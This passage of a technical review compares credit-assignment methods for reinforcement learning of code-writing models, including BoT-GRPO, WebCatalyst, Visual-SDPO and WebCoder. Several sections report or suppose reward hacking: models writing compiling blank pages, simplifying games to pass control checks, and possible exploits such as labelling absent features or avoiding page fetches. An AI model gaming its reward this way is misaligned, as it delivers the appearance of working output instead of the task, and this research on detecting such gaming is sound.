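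The bound rules out large reversals but not small ones. Shaping gives a stronger guarantee because it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting point. The theorem by Ng and colleagues implies that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

For React, it is hard to tell how tight the bound is, because the paper gives no value for $w_\ell$ in those experiments and penalties from neighbouring lines add up. In the middle of a long run of lines that the compiler flags, a token gets 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4 times the penalty for one line. Dividing the compiler's penalties by the number of flagged lines would prevent this, but the paper describes that step as optional.

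More importantly, the bound applies to rewards, while training uses advantages. When every program in a group has the same global reward, the local rewards alone determine the advantages, and dividing by $\sigma$ cancels their weight. This effect made Wang's agents collapse. It may also explain why the weight hardly mattered in mathematics, where the share of problems solved at the first attempt stayed between 8.3% and 10.4% with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Ordinary GRPO solved 6.6% of problems per attempt, and at that rate at least 58% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. In those groups, a tenfold smaller weight can leave the advantages almost unchanged.

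### Faster progress towards code that compiles

The main React experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, with eight requests per step and eight programs per request. The test used 203 other requests. A program counted as compiling only if a browser could also render it without an error.

With BoT-GRPO, more than 80% of programs compiled by step 40. With ordinary GRPO, almost none did until step 75, and the rate approached 80% only near step 90. These figures imply a speedup of about 2.25 times, but the paper reports up to 1.9 times, so the exact factor is uncertain. BoT-GRPO's lead is clearer, because two improved versions of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, also took until step 65 or 70. DAPO skips groups whose rewards are all equal and allows larger increases in a token's probability. GSPO limits the size of each update for whole programs instead of single tokens.

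The worked example suggests why ordinary GRPO was so slow to start. When no program in a group compiles, the compiler's part of the global reward is the same for all of them, so only their scores from the linter and the judges can differ. The line penalties provide information about compiling from the first step.

BoT-GRPO, DAPO and GSPO later reached similar levels on this measure, all between 88% and 94%. To compare how the pages looked, Yang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 pairs of screenshots in both orders and asked which app was better. The ranges cover different points in training, and ties count as half a win.

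| BoT-GRPO against | Share of comparisons won (%) |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 62–90 |
| PURE | 67–78 |
| GSPO | 56–78 |
| DAPO | 58–63 |

The judge in this test wasn't the one used in training, but both are Claude models, so they may share preferences.

The GRPO baseline is reasonably fair. Its reward used the same four sources and left out only the line penalties, so BoT-GRPO's main extra information was the location of the faults. BoT-GRPO also adds little computation, since compiler and linter messages take almost none to produce and the code judge's list of faulty lines comes from the same call as its overall score.

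PURE's compile rate reached about 84%, then fell to 61% after step 70. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to an unbounded sum of step rewards. That explanation doesn't fit PURE, because it takes the minimum of the step scores, and Cheng and colleagues designed it to keep its values within the range of a single reward. The cause might instead be how Yang and colleagues adapted PURE to line penalties, or chance in a single run.

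Most results in the paper come from one random seed, and the authors treat the speedups as upper bounds. The three models tested have only 3 to 4 billion parameters. BoT-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO on all of them, but two, SmolLM3-3B and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, reached compile rates of only 60% to 70%. The experiments didn't separate the effect of length weighting from that of local credit. The weighting probably matters less, since ordinary GRPO already counts each program once in its average.

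### Pages that compile and show nothing

The compiler and the linter take almost no compute to run, so Yang and colleagues tried training on their feedback alone. The compile rate rose to about 74%, but the quality of the screenshots stopped improving. The model had learned to write a bare skeleton, such as a heading and a few labelled input boxes, followed by meaningless text. One program, meant to be a crop rotation planner, had a heading, two input boxes and a button whose code turned into repeated words, and the browser showed only a blank page.

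Two attributes in that program also lack a closing quotation mark, which would normally cause a compile error, so the compile check may have been too lenient. A stricter check would not have removed the incentive, though, because an empty component is valid code.

Line penalties don't help here, because a blank page can have no faulty lines. They can only take reward away from code the model has written, so the model can best avoid them by writing a short, simple program. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* avoids attributing failed clicks to specific lines, partly because the cause may be missing code.

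Adding the judge that reads the code solved the problem. This judge grades whether the app does what the user asked, so an almost empty app gets a low score even if it compiles. In the standard setup it also names up to three bad lines, but the overall score is probably what stopped the hack, because penalizing lines can't make a missing feature more likely. The judge that views the screenshot further improved spacing and legibility, but training was stable without it.

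A natural next step is to have the screenshot judge name lines too. An appendix to the paper tests this and measures how far the compile rate fell from its peak by the end of training:

| Use of the screenshot judge | Fall in compile rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Overall score only | 5.0 |
| Score and lines in one call, full weight | 23.6 |
| Score and lines in one call, weight of 0.2 | 10.8 |
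| Score first, lines in a second call | 2.0 |

In the one-call versions, the judge sees the code while it scores the picture, despite a prompt to ignore the code until later. The two-call version fixes the score before the judge sees any code. This removed the instability, but with single runs, the difference between 2.0 and 5.0 is too small to count as an improvement. The test also doesn't show whether naming lines made the pages look better. Visual faults are hard to assign to lines. For example, cramped text may come from a style set on a container many lines above it.

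Simple signals also worked better in the mathematics experiments. Ignoring every step after the first mistake worked well, while grading each step separately barely changed the model's performance.

### Where a running program first goes wrong

Early work on ordinary programs, which tests can check automatically, was limited because a compiler can't locate a mistake in a program that runs and gives the wrong answer. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) penalised the line named in a Python error message. It penalised the whole program if the program ran out of time, and no line for errors that couldn't be located reliably, such as wrong indentation. The line penalties raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 1.37% to 1.41%, and the share solved within 1,000 attempts from 18.3% to 19.3%.

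Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *StepCoder*, excluded code that never ran during the tests, since it can't have affected the result. On APPS+, their own collection of programming problems, StepCoder solved 36.1% with this exclusion and 35.5% without it. Much of the improvement over ordinary PPO, which solved 31.7%, came from first letting the model finish partly written solutions. If every line of a faulty program runs, StepCoder penalizes the entire program.

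Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, look for the place where a running program first goes wrong. For each problem they have a correct reference solution. When the model's program fails a test, the method runs both programs on the same input and records their variables after each block of code. A second language model, the debugger, compares the two records and finds the first block where they differ. That block receives the program's entire advantage $A$:

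$$a_t = \frac{A}{m} \text{ for each of the } m \text{ tokens in the block}, \qquad a_t = 0 \text{ elsewhere}$$

One of their example programs should find the length of the longest strictly increasing sequence that can be picked, in order, from a list of numbers. For 1, 3, 3, 5 the answer is 3, but the faulty program returns 4 because it uses `>=` where it needs `>`. The faulty and correct programs first differ when they compare the two 3s, so the update applies only to the block with that comparison.

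About 35% of the programs in training ran but failed a test. Another 8% stopped with an error, and for these the advantage applies to the line identified in the error message. The remaining programs were correct or broke structural rules taken from the reference, and for these the advantage applies equally to every token.

This is a redistributed advantage, since the total stays the same. Concentrating it on fewer tokens can reduce noise considerably. *BoostAPR* (2026), a method for repairing programs, estimates that if 20 of the 100 tokens in a patch are real edits, assigning credit perfectly to those 20 cuts the variance of the updates fivefold. But concentrating a fixed total also makes the update larger. If different tokens' contributions to the update are roughly independent, moving the advantage from 200 tokens to 10 makes the update about 4.5 times as large.

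A control that puts the advantage on a random block separates the two effects. Kumar and colleagues ran this control and several others with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on two standard sets of short Python problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. The debugger had 7 billion parameters unless otherwise noted.

| Where the advantage goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
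| No training | 78.6 | 65.4 |
| Whole program (ordinary GRPO) | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| Random block that ran | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| Last difference from the reference | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| First difference | 82.1 | 68.9 |
| First difference, 1.5-billion-parameter debugger | 78.9 | 66.1 |
| First difference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as debugger | 83.7 | 67.8 |

The method scores 3.1 points higher than GRPO on HumanEval and 1.5 higher on MBPP, and takes 18% more training time. Choosing the block at random removes almost all of the gain, so finding the right block seems to matter more than the larger update. This control also suggests that the extra prompts contribute little, although they tell the model what structure to use and the GRPO baseline didn't get them. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 3.1 points is about five problems, not much more than chance could produce.

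With the smallest debugger, the method did no better than ordinary GRPO. The model scored 78.9%, up from 78.6% before training. Kumar and colleagues cite this run as evidence that the model isn't just copying its debugger, which solves only 70.7%. This is weak evidence because the model already outscored the debugger before training. The stronger evidence is that imitating programs written by the debugger lowered the score to 60.9%.

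The published formulas can also reinforce mistakes. A program's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, and APPS+, which supplied the training problems, has about three tests per problem. Suppose four programs pass three, two, one and no tests. The average reward is 0.5, so the second program has an advantage of +0.17 although it contains a mistake. The method assigns all of that advantage to the block with the mistake, which makes the mistake more likely. In a 200-token program with a 10-token block, the upward push on each token of the mistake is 20 times as strong as in ordinary GRPO. Concentrating the advantage on the faulty block only when it is negative would avoid this.

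Using a reference solution brings back a problem with imitation, which is that a correct program can score lower than a wrong one because it takes a different approach. A program that passes every test but breaks one of the structural rules gets a reward of zero. The method could be tried on charts, since many charts in training sets come with the program that drew them, but a React app written from a short request has no reference program to compare with.

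## Tracing a score back to the code that earned it

A browser game written from a short request has no reference program either, but when a player presses a key, the browser can report which functions ran. The WebCatalyst method in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* uses these reports to determine which code a game's score should affect most. Each game still gets one score, and the advantage averaged over its tokens stays the same.

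With this tracing, training reached a comparable score in a little over half as many steps. Games had earlier worked better but looked worse, and this problem went away only when the researchers changed the score itself.

### Playing the games

The researchers collected Reddit posts about games and rewrote them as requests. At each training step, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, writes five games for each of 16 requests. The main results come from step 40, after 640 requests.

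GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial model, plays each game for up to eight turns. On each turn, it looks at a screenshot and chooses an action, such as a click or a key press, while the browser's clock is paused. A step judge compares screenshots from before and after the action to decide whether the action succeeded. A final judge reads the step reports and scores the game from 0 to 100. Reliable controls and a good match to the request each have a weight of 0.2, stable graphics and attractive screenshots 0.15 each, and three other qualities 0.1 each.

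Playing and judging the 80 games in one step takes about 40 minutes and costs about $27, so it is worth learning as much as possible from each score.

### From a call stack to an advantage

Suppose a game contains these two functions:

```
function moveShip(dx) { ship.x += dx; }
function onKey(e) { if (e.key === "ArrowLeft") moveShip(-5); }
```

When the player presses the left arrow, the browser calls `onKey`, which calls `moveShip`. The list of functions active at that moment is the call stack. The function now running, `moveShip`, has depth 0, and its caller, `onKey`, has depth 1. If the step judge decides that the key press succeeded, WebCatalyst finds the tokens of both functions in the model's output and gives each token $k$ a weight and an advantage:

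$$w_k = \max\big(0,\; 1 + \beta\,\mathrm{sgn}(A)\,\gamma^{d_k}\big), \qquad \hat A_k = A\,\frac{w_k}{\mathrm{mean}(w)}$$

Here $A$ is the game's ordinary GRPO advantage, $\mathrm{sgn}(A)$ is its sign, and $d_k$ is the token's smallest depth in any successful action. The settings are $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Untraced tokens have a weight of 1. Dividing by the mean weight keeps the average advantage at $A$.

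Suppose each function makes up a tenth of the game's tokens:

| Code | Share of tokens | Advantage if $A = 1$ | Advantage if $A = -1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `moveShip`, depth 0 | 10% | 1.37 | −0.55 |
| `onKey`, depth 1 | 10% | 1.32 | −0.61 |
| Everything else | 80% | 0.91 | −1.10 |

Code that worked gets extra credit when the whole attempt scores well and less blame when the attempt scores badly. This effect weakens slowly with depth, so the main difference is between traced and untraced code.

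Suppose a good game and a bad one contain the same working `moveShip`. Under ordinary GRPO, the function gets pushes of 1 and −1, which cancel. Under WebCatalyst, its pushes add up to 0.82, so training makes the function more likely, while the untraced code gets a net push of −0.19. WebCatalyst redistributes credit within each game, but across a group of games it acts like a small local reward for code that runs during successful actions.

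A model could exploit this by moving irrelevant code into functions that run whenever the player presses a key. The researchers don't report this happening, but the share of code at depth 0 rose from 10.6% to 13.2% during training. They interpret the rise as more effort on interaction logic. It could also reflect the increase in successful actions, from 48.0% to 67.4%, because each additional success can mark more code as traced.

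### Why only successes leave a trace

WebCatalyst ignores the call stacks of failed actions because they may not show what went wrong. If a player presses the space bar and nothing happens, the cause may be a function that the model never wrote. The call stack then contains only code that didn't cause the failure, or nothing at all. An action may also fail because the player clicked in the wrong place.

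In a below-average game, code that no successful action used gets more than its usual share of the blame, as the bottom row of the table shows. That is reasonable for a broken control, but the tracer covers only JavaScript functions. The HTML layout and style rules are never traced, so they get extra blame in such a game even if they are correct.

### First a better score, then finer credit

The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time and tested the results on two benchmarks. Cookie-Bench Mini Games has 156 game requests, and its total score is the average of the aesthetics and functionality scores. WebGen-Bench has 101 requests for ordinary web pages. In both benchmarks, the models that operate and grade the pages are different from the ones used in training.

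| Training | Aesthetics | Functionality | Games total | WebGen-Bench accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 81.5 | 56.1 | 68.8 | 48.8 |
| Score from playing the game | 71.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 | 52.2 |
| With a reference from the original model | 82.7 | 57.3 | 70.0 | 55.5 |
| With a reference from GPT-5.5 instead | 82.3 | 58.2 | 70.3 | 56.8 |
| With the GPT-5.5 reference and tracing | 87.5 | 63.2 | 75.3 | 56.9 |

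Training on the score from playing improved the controls but made the graphics worse. The model had learned to simplify its pictures and leave out features while keeping a few controls that the player could easily check. The scoring favored this trade, because losing ten points for screenshot aesthetics lowers the game's score by only 1.5 points. The final judge also sees only the step judge's notes and grades, not the screenshots.

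This measure was faulty. If a plain game that works scores higher than an attractive one that works almost as well, crediting the right functions only makes the model learn to write plain games sooner. Tracing might even have made things worse by moving credit from the layout to the controls. This is an inference from the formula, since the researchers didn't test tracing without a reference.

Their remedy, called Visual Anchor, compares the game with one that another model wrote for the same request. It takes the best screenshot of each, and a judge decides how much worse the new game looks, from 0 to 100. The reward becomes

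$$r = \frac{R_{\text{play}} - D}{100},$$

where $R_{\text{play}}$ is the score from playing and $D$ is the visual shortfall. A game that scores 80 but looks 30 points worse than its reference gets 0.5. Looking better than the reference earns nothing extra.

Visual Anchor restored aesthetics even though every token in a game still received the same advantage. Reference screenshots from the original model's games at first worked almost as well as those from GPT-5.5, but several measures declined later in training. Presumably, with a weak reference, the penalty disappears while the model still has plenty to improve.

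Once the score ranked the games sensibly, coarse credit was the remaining problem. Tracing, called Action-Trace Credit, raised the games total by five points. Aesthetics gained slightly more than functionality, which is odd because the method follows controls. Many games draw their graphics with JavaScript functions that run during play, so the trace may reach the graphics too. Some of the gains may also be luck, because the comparison seems to rest on one training run for each version.

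On ordinary web pages, tracing changed the speed of learning more than the result. WebGen-Bench accuracy reached 56% to 57% around step 30 with tracing and around step 70 without it, so the untraced row in the table may come from a later step than the traced one. In training, the untraced model needed about 1.84 times as many steps to reach a comparable reward. At $27 a step, a 40-step run with tracing would cost about $900 less than an equally good run without it.

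The experiments include no control that marks random functions, but larger updates are an unlikely explanation because the typical size of the advantages rises by only 1.5% in the example above.

### From an unmet requirement to a line of code

In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace failures instead of successes. They trained Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, to write small web apps. Each request comes with a list of requirements. A poker quiz, for example, has 17, including a ten-second timer in easy mode and a running accuracy percentage.

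Claude Opus 4.8 reads the app's code without running it and reports which requirements it fails. An app with a syntax error scores 0, and one that can't run for another reason scores 0.1. Every other app scores

$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P),$$

where $P$ is the sum of the penalties, capped just below 1. A penalty ranges from 0.02 for a small flaw in a visual effect to 0.35 for a missing core feature. So far this is a checklist added into one number.

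The judge also has to quote the code responsible for each failure. In simplified form, one example from the paper is this fault in the poker quiz:

```
if (choice === answer) {
  right += 1;
  total += 1;
}
showAccuracy(100 * right / total);
```

The variable `total` should count every answer but counts only correct ones, so the accuracy shows 100% from the first correct answer on. The penalty is 0.12, and an app with no other fault scores 0.904. An ordinary program finds the code the judge quoted in the source, then adds related code, such as the function containing the fault, the functions that call it and any code that uses the same variables.

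The location of the fault then changes the weight of the app's GRPO advantage:

| Code | App below its group's average | App at or above average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted as faulty | 3 | 1 |
| Related to the fault | 1.5 | 1 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1.2 |

The right-hand column keeps the method from tripling the reward for a bug in a good app. Training still makes that bug more likely, though slightly less so than the code around it. But if the same bug appears in one app with an advantage of 1 and another with −1, the two pushes add up to 1 − 3 = −2, so training discourages it. Training would not discourage a bug that appears only in above-average apps.

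If all eight apps for a request get the same score, their advantages are zero and the weights have nothing to act on.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive apps:

| Training | Apps that pass (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.85 |
| Reward of 1 if the app meets every requirement, otherwise 0 | 27.00 |
| Graded score | 33.00 |
| Graded score, faulty code always penalized | 37.00 |
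| Graded score, weights from the table above | 41.25 |

The comparison between 33.00 and 41.25 is unusually fair because both methods compute the score from the same kinds of faults found by the judge. The method that reached 41.25 has only one extra piece of information, where the faults are. That added 8.25 points, more than the 6 points gained by replacing the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one.

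One remaining doubt is that the weights don't average to one, so they change how much each app contributes to the update as well as how that contribution is spread across its code. An above-average app with no reported faults, for example, gets a weight of 1.2 throughout. The optimiser, Muon, rescales each update, which should cancel much of the change in overall size but not the change in balance between good and bad apps. The other doubt is that, again, no run put the same weights on randomly chosen code.

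Always penalizing faulty code is closer to a true local reward than using weights that keep the sign of the app's advantage, because it can make a bug less likely even in an app that scored better than its group. But it performed worse. Jin and colleagues argue that it did so because it overrides the comparison between apps. The judge's mistakes may be another reason. If the judge wrongly flags working code in a good app, the weights that keep the sign only drop from 1.2 to 1 for that code, while always penalizing flagged code trains the model to avoid it.

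A judge that only reads the code seems likely to make mistakes. For WebCatalyst, the researchers rated more than 70 outputs without knowing which model had made each one. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.065 with the scores Gemini 3.1 Pro gave after reading the source, and 0.812 with the scores GPT-5.6 Terra gave after using the pages. Reading the code probably works better for a narrow question, such as whether a counter includes wrong answers, than for judging how good an app is to use.

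The gains carried over to ArtifactsBench, a benchmark with different tasks and scoring, where the score rose from 71.7 after fine-tuning to 76.2. On MiniAppBench, however, the pass rate rose from 24% to 40% for games but fell from 32% to 24% for tools.

### A separate advantage for each part of an answer

WebCatalyst and the method of Jin and colleagues both start from one advantage for the whole program. In *AnchorCredit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) compute a separate advantage for each part of the answer and apply it to the text associated with that part. They haven't tested this on drawing code. In their main task, a model looks at a product's picture and description, reasons in words, and then gives the product's packaged weight, its packaged dimensions and whether it can be folded.

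The method links the reasoning to the answer through the model's attention, the internal values that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. If the tokens of the predicted weight attend strongly to a sentence, that sentence probably concerns the weight. The method compares the attention each sentence receives from the three parts of the answer. If no part stands out clearly enough, the sentence keeps the advantage of the whole response.

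One recorded response, about a pair of earbuds, got two parts right or nearly right and one badly wrong:

| Part | Prediction | Correct value | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under AnchorCredit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 50 g | 40 g | 1.62 | 1.68 |
| Dimensions | 65 × 65 × 35 mm | 125 × 116 × 24 mm | 1.62 | −0.30 |
| Foldable | No | No | 1.62 | 0.72 |

GRPO would reinforce the faulty reasoning about size because the response as a whole was good. AnchorCredit discourages that reasoning, just as comparing the suns separately would discourage the misplaced sun in rollout D.

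With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the error in weight fell from 30.9% under GRPO to 25.1%, and the error in dimensions fell from 22.5% to 19.7%. These figures come from one training run for each method. Averaged over three runs, the weight error fell from 28.4% to 26.1%, less than half the reduction seen in the single runs. Few of the experiments on drawing repeat their training runs, so their gains could also shrink when averaged over several runs.

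The weight error fell to 25.3% when only the reasoning tokens received their own advantages, but stayed at 30.8% when only the final answer's tokens did. For a model that plans a chart in words before writing the code, assigning credit to the plan may therefore matter more than assigning it to the code.

The method also raised the share of fully correct answers in a dialogue task from 75.3% to 81.3%. On RAMS, where a model extracts facts about events from news articles, the gain of 0.45 points was within the margin of error.

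### A teacher that sees the rendering

An advantage can only make the code that the model wrote more or less likely, and doesn't indicate what the model should write instead. Dong (2026), in *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback*, gets that information from a second copy of the same model, called the teacher.

The student writes a program from the request alone. The teacher receives the request, a rendering of the student's program and a table of detected defects. It computes its own probability for each possible token at each position in the student's code, without writing a new program. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

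Suppose the student places a chart's legend at the upper right, where it covers a line. Before writing that position, the student gave "right" a probability of 0.7 and "left" 0.2. The teacher, which has seen the overlap, gives "right" 0.2 and "left" 0.7. The student learns that "right" was a poor choice and that "left" would have been better.

The method, Visual-SDPO, gives more weight to code that drew something defective. For charts, it records which line of Python drew each element and where that element appears. Each statement $s$ then gets the weight

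$$w_s = 1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\mathrm{resp}(s),$$

where $\mathrm{resp}(s)$ is the overlap between the defect and what the statement drew, measured by intersection over union, and $\alpha$ sets the largest possible weight. With $\alpha = 3$ and an overlap of 0.5, the statement's tokens count twice as much as ordinary ones. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the overall size of the loss about the same.

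Overlap only roughly identifies the code responsible for an error. If the labels collide because the whole figure is too small, the error comes from the statement that sets the figure's size. That statement either draws nothing or covers the entire canvas, so its overlap with a collision that takes up 2% of the canvas is at most 0.02, which gives it a weight of at most 1.04. A missing legend has no corresponding statement. But since every token keeps a weight of at least 1, the teacher can still correct code that the overlap misses.

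Dong combined this loss with an ordinary GRPO reward and trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, separately for charts, web pages and slides:

| Training | Charts (ChartMimic) | Web pages (Design2Code) | Slides (AeSlides) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 67.9 | 72.1 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.6 | 77.0 | 52.8 |
| Teacher that sees reference code | 77.0 | 78.6 | – |
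| GRPO | 76.2 | 80.0 | 58.2 |
| Visual-SDPO | 78.6 | 82.6 | 60.7 |

Visual-SDPO beat GRPO by 2.4 to 2.6 points and matched GRPO's final performance with about 29% as many rollouts on average. The finished model doesn't need the teacher or the renderer.

These results give little evidence on whether tracing helps. Dong reports no version in which all statements have equal weight, so the teacher alone could account for the whole gain. On web pages, the largest improvements over GRPO were in matching page blocks and in position. That is consistent with the weights helping to correct layout, but a teacher that sees the page would probably improve layout without them.

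Dong's approach also depends on how well the model can learn from a picture of its own output. In *Render-in-the-Loop*, GPT-5 drew worse when it could see its unfinished drawing. If the teacher misreads the rendering, the error passes to the student at every affected token, and the GRPO term has to correct it.

### When the link is wrong

A wrong link does more damage when the method relies on it more strongly. Suppose a 200-token program has an advantage of −1, and a method wrongly assigns blame to a correct block of ten tokens. The execution-tracing method of Kumar and colleagues puts the whole advantage on that block, so each of its tokens gets 20 times the blame it would under ordinary GRPO. With the weights of Jin and colleagues, each gets three times the blame. The corresponding mistake in WebCatalyst is to miss a successful action, which would roughly double the blame on `moveShip`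 in the earlier example, from −0.55 to about −1. AnchorCredit can turn praise into blame if it links a good sentence to the wrong part of the answer.

Weak links between scores and code seem to waste the benefit of local credit more often than they cause serious harm. With a random block or a weak debugger, the models trained by Kumar and colleagues performed close to ordinary GRPO, at worst 1.3 points below it. Performance fell steadily as they let more of the advantage reach code outside the chosen block, so spreading the advantage loses part of the gain when the links are good.

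AnchorCredit's links are imperfect but far better than chance. Li and colleagues checked them against labels from GPT-5.6 Terra on the untrained model's responses and found an F1 score of 76.5%, compared with 61.1% for keyword matching and 34.1% for random links. They also tested two stricter thresholds for the difference in attention needed to link a sentence to part of the answer. The error in weight rose from 25.1% to 27.9% and 28.8%, closer to GRPO's 30.9%, but predictions of foldability improved slightly. The best threshold may therefore differ from one part of the answer to another.

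In WebCatalyst, the same model supplies the score and decides which actions succeeded, so a poor judge can make both unreliable. The researchers replaced GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge with Qwen3.6-27B, whose scores correlated at only 0.613 with human ratings. Functionality still rose from 56.1 to 62.4, but aesthetics fell from 81.5 to 75.4, leaving the games total almost unchanged at 68.9. With Qwen3.8-27B, a later open model with a correlation of 0.838, the total reached 72.4 and WebGen-Bench accuracy was 59.0%, the highest with any of the three judges.

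## Credit across the stages of a longer build

A large web project is too much to write in one go, so the model edits files, runs the application, looks at the result and revises, often for more than a hundred turns. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to whole stages of this work. Removing the stage credit lowered the model's average score on a website benchmark from 62.4 to 52.6, though most or all of that drop may come from sites that failed to start.

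They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with GRPO, using 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. In some tasks the model builds a site from a written description, in others it copies a screenshot, and in later ones it copies a screenshot and then extends the copy. In the first part of training, the median rollout had 153 turns and about 364,000 tokens, several times what the model can read at once.

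### The final score

When the model finishes, a separate program builds the project, finds its entry page and opens it in a browser. The reward is

$$R = G \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $G$ is 1 if all three checks succeed and 0 otherwise, $v_i$ is a grade from 0 to 1 for requirement $i$ of a checklist, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. A project that doesn't build or render therefore gets nothing, however good its code.

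When a site is described in words, 60% of the score comes from software that checks for the required sections and counts their contents. The other 40% comes from a judge model that grades a screenshot. When the task is to copy a site, a pixel comparison replaces the software check. Running out of time lowers the score by 0.1.

No one tests the site by clicking on it. For a site specified by a text description, the judge estimates from the screenshot whether it would work. That grade has a weight of only 7%, so an online shop whose buttons do nothing can still score above 0.9.

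### Progress from stage to stage

When the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the system replaces older parts with a summary but leaves the project files unchanged. Each such replacement ends a stage. Dou and colleagues chose stages over single edits because an edit's effect is visible only after the model builds and runs the project.

Let $\Phi_k$ be the estimated share of the checklist that the project meets when stage $k$ begins, and $K$ the number of stages. The method uses potential-based shaping and gives each stage the sum of its own change in this estimate and all later changes:

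$$b_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K-1}\gamma^{\,j-k}\big(\gamma\Phi_{j+1}-\Phi_j\big) = \gamma^{K-k}\,\Phi_K-\Phi_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.995. The last stage gets $b_K = 0$, because the final score already covers its result. The method then subtracts the average over the rollout's tokens and adds the difference to the ordinary GRPO advantage $A$:

$$\hat A_k = A + b_k - \frac{\sum_j n_j b_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

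Here $n_k$ is the number of tokens in stage $k$. This centring keeps the rollout's average advantage at $A$. The method also limits each adjustment to between −5 and 5, but the limit never applies because the estimates lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model builds a shop in three stages of equal length. The first stage produces most of the pages, the second adds a filter that breaks the product list, and the third repairs the list and finishes the site. With $A = 1$ and $\gamma$ rounded to 1, the advantages are:

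| Stage | Estimate at its start | $b_k$ | Advantage | Advantage if stage 2 had broken nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The second stage gets the least credit, mainly because it started from a high estimate. Breaking the list lowers its credit by only 0.07, and the first stage's credit falls by the same amount although that stage broke nothing. This happens because the discounting is slow. As in IR4RL with $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel, so anything that goes wrong later lowers the credit of every earlier stage.

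The starting estimate also has no effect on the average update, because it depends only on work done before the stage. After centring, only the rollout's average estimate remains, and all the rollout's tokens share it. So on average the method should act much like an extra whole-rollout reward for getting the required content onto the page early.

There is some doubt about the formula. The example takes $\Phi_k$ as the estimate at the start of stage $k$, but the paper also uses $\Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}$ for the progress made in stage $k$, which would make $\Phi_k$ the estimate at the end of the stage. The formula would then credit each stage with the next stage's progress. If the finished shop had an estimate of 0.9, the stage that broke the list would get an advantage of 1.23, the highest of the three.

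Because the adjustments are added, they can change the sign of an advantage, which the multipliers in WebCatalyst cannot do. With $A = 0.2$, the second stage would get an advantage of −0.07. But the final score usually has a far larger effect. Rewards within a group typically had a standard deviation of 0.078, so a final score 0.08 higher raises the advantage of the whole rollout by about 1.

The penalty for making the output worse is even weaker in long rollouts. To save computation, training keeps at most six stages from each rollout: the first, the last and those with the largest gains. A stage that lowers the estimate is therefore the most likely to be dropped. Its tokens are then given the advantage calculated for the next kept stage, which may be the one that repaired the damage.

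### How a stage can look better than it is

For sites described in words, the estimate changes only when the model fetches a page from its own running application. Software then checks how much of each requirement's expected content appears in the page's text. The estimate does not cover design, whether anything works, or how many items a section contains, because counting items requires the structure of the finished page.

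A model could exploit this by not fetching a page after it breaks the product list, which keeps the estimate at 0.6 and gives the second stage 0.80 instead of 0.73. It could also write "Cart" and "Checkout" on a page that has neither feature. The checklist is hidden, but the user's request reveals much of it, and the software check at the end matches text in the same way. The main safeguard is the judge that grades the final screenshot. Fetching the wrong page can also make the estimate too low, since a contact page may lack the product names and make it seem that the shop has lost them.

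For copies of a screenshot, the researchers had no such checklist and used a cruder measure of the source files:

| What the measure looks for | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| The main file no longer contains the starting placeholder | 0.30 |
| Lines of code written | 0.20 |
| Component files | 0.20 |
| Files that other files actually import | 0.15 |
| Styling | 0.15 |

The measure of each stage's work doesn't depend on what the page looks like. A model could earn credit by splitting its code into many small components, though each part of the measure is capped. A typing error that leaves the page blank hardly changes the measure, so the stage that introduced the error might lose no credit. The method also assigns a file to the first stage whose messages mention it, so a plan that lists file names could earn credit before the model writes the files. Comparing a rendering with the screenshot at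 the end of each stage would avoid most of these problems, and the final reward already uses that comparison once.

Dou and colleagues don't report any of these hacks, but they do report that the share of copying rollouts that used the screenshot tool fell from 80% to 67% in the first part of training, then later recovered to 79%. In one copying rollout, the model kept cropping the target image and opening the result, although the system returned only a notice that it had omitted the image. The project still contained placeholder content at the end and scored 0.031. The fall in tool use looks as if the model was learning not to take screenshots, but stage credit can't have rewarded that here, because the measure for copies ignores fetched pages.

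### How much of the gain is delivery?

Vision2Web, the main test of stage credit, requires models to build 66 multi-page websites. The average score combines visual similarity with the share of functional tests passed, and a site that doesn't start gets zero for both. To estimate the average score among sites that started, the last column below divides the average score by the share of sites that started. This is approximate because the benchmark may not give every site equal weight.

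| Model | Sites that started (%) | Average score | Score per site that started |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 48.5 | 41.1 | 85 |
| Trained without stage credit | 66.7 | 52.6 | 79 |
| Trained on only the first 65,536 tokens of each rollout | 72.7 | 54.9 | 76 |
| Full method | 80.3 | 62.4 | 78 |

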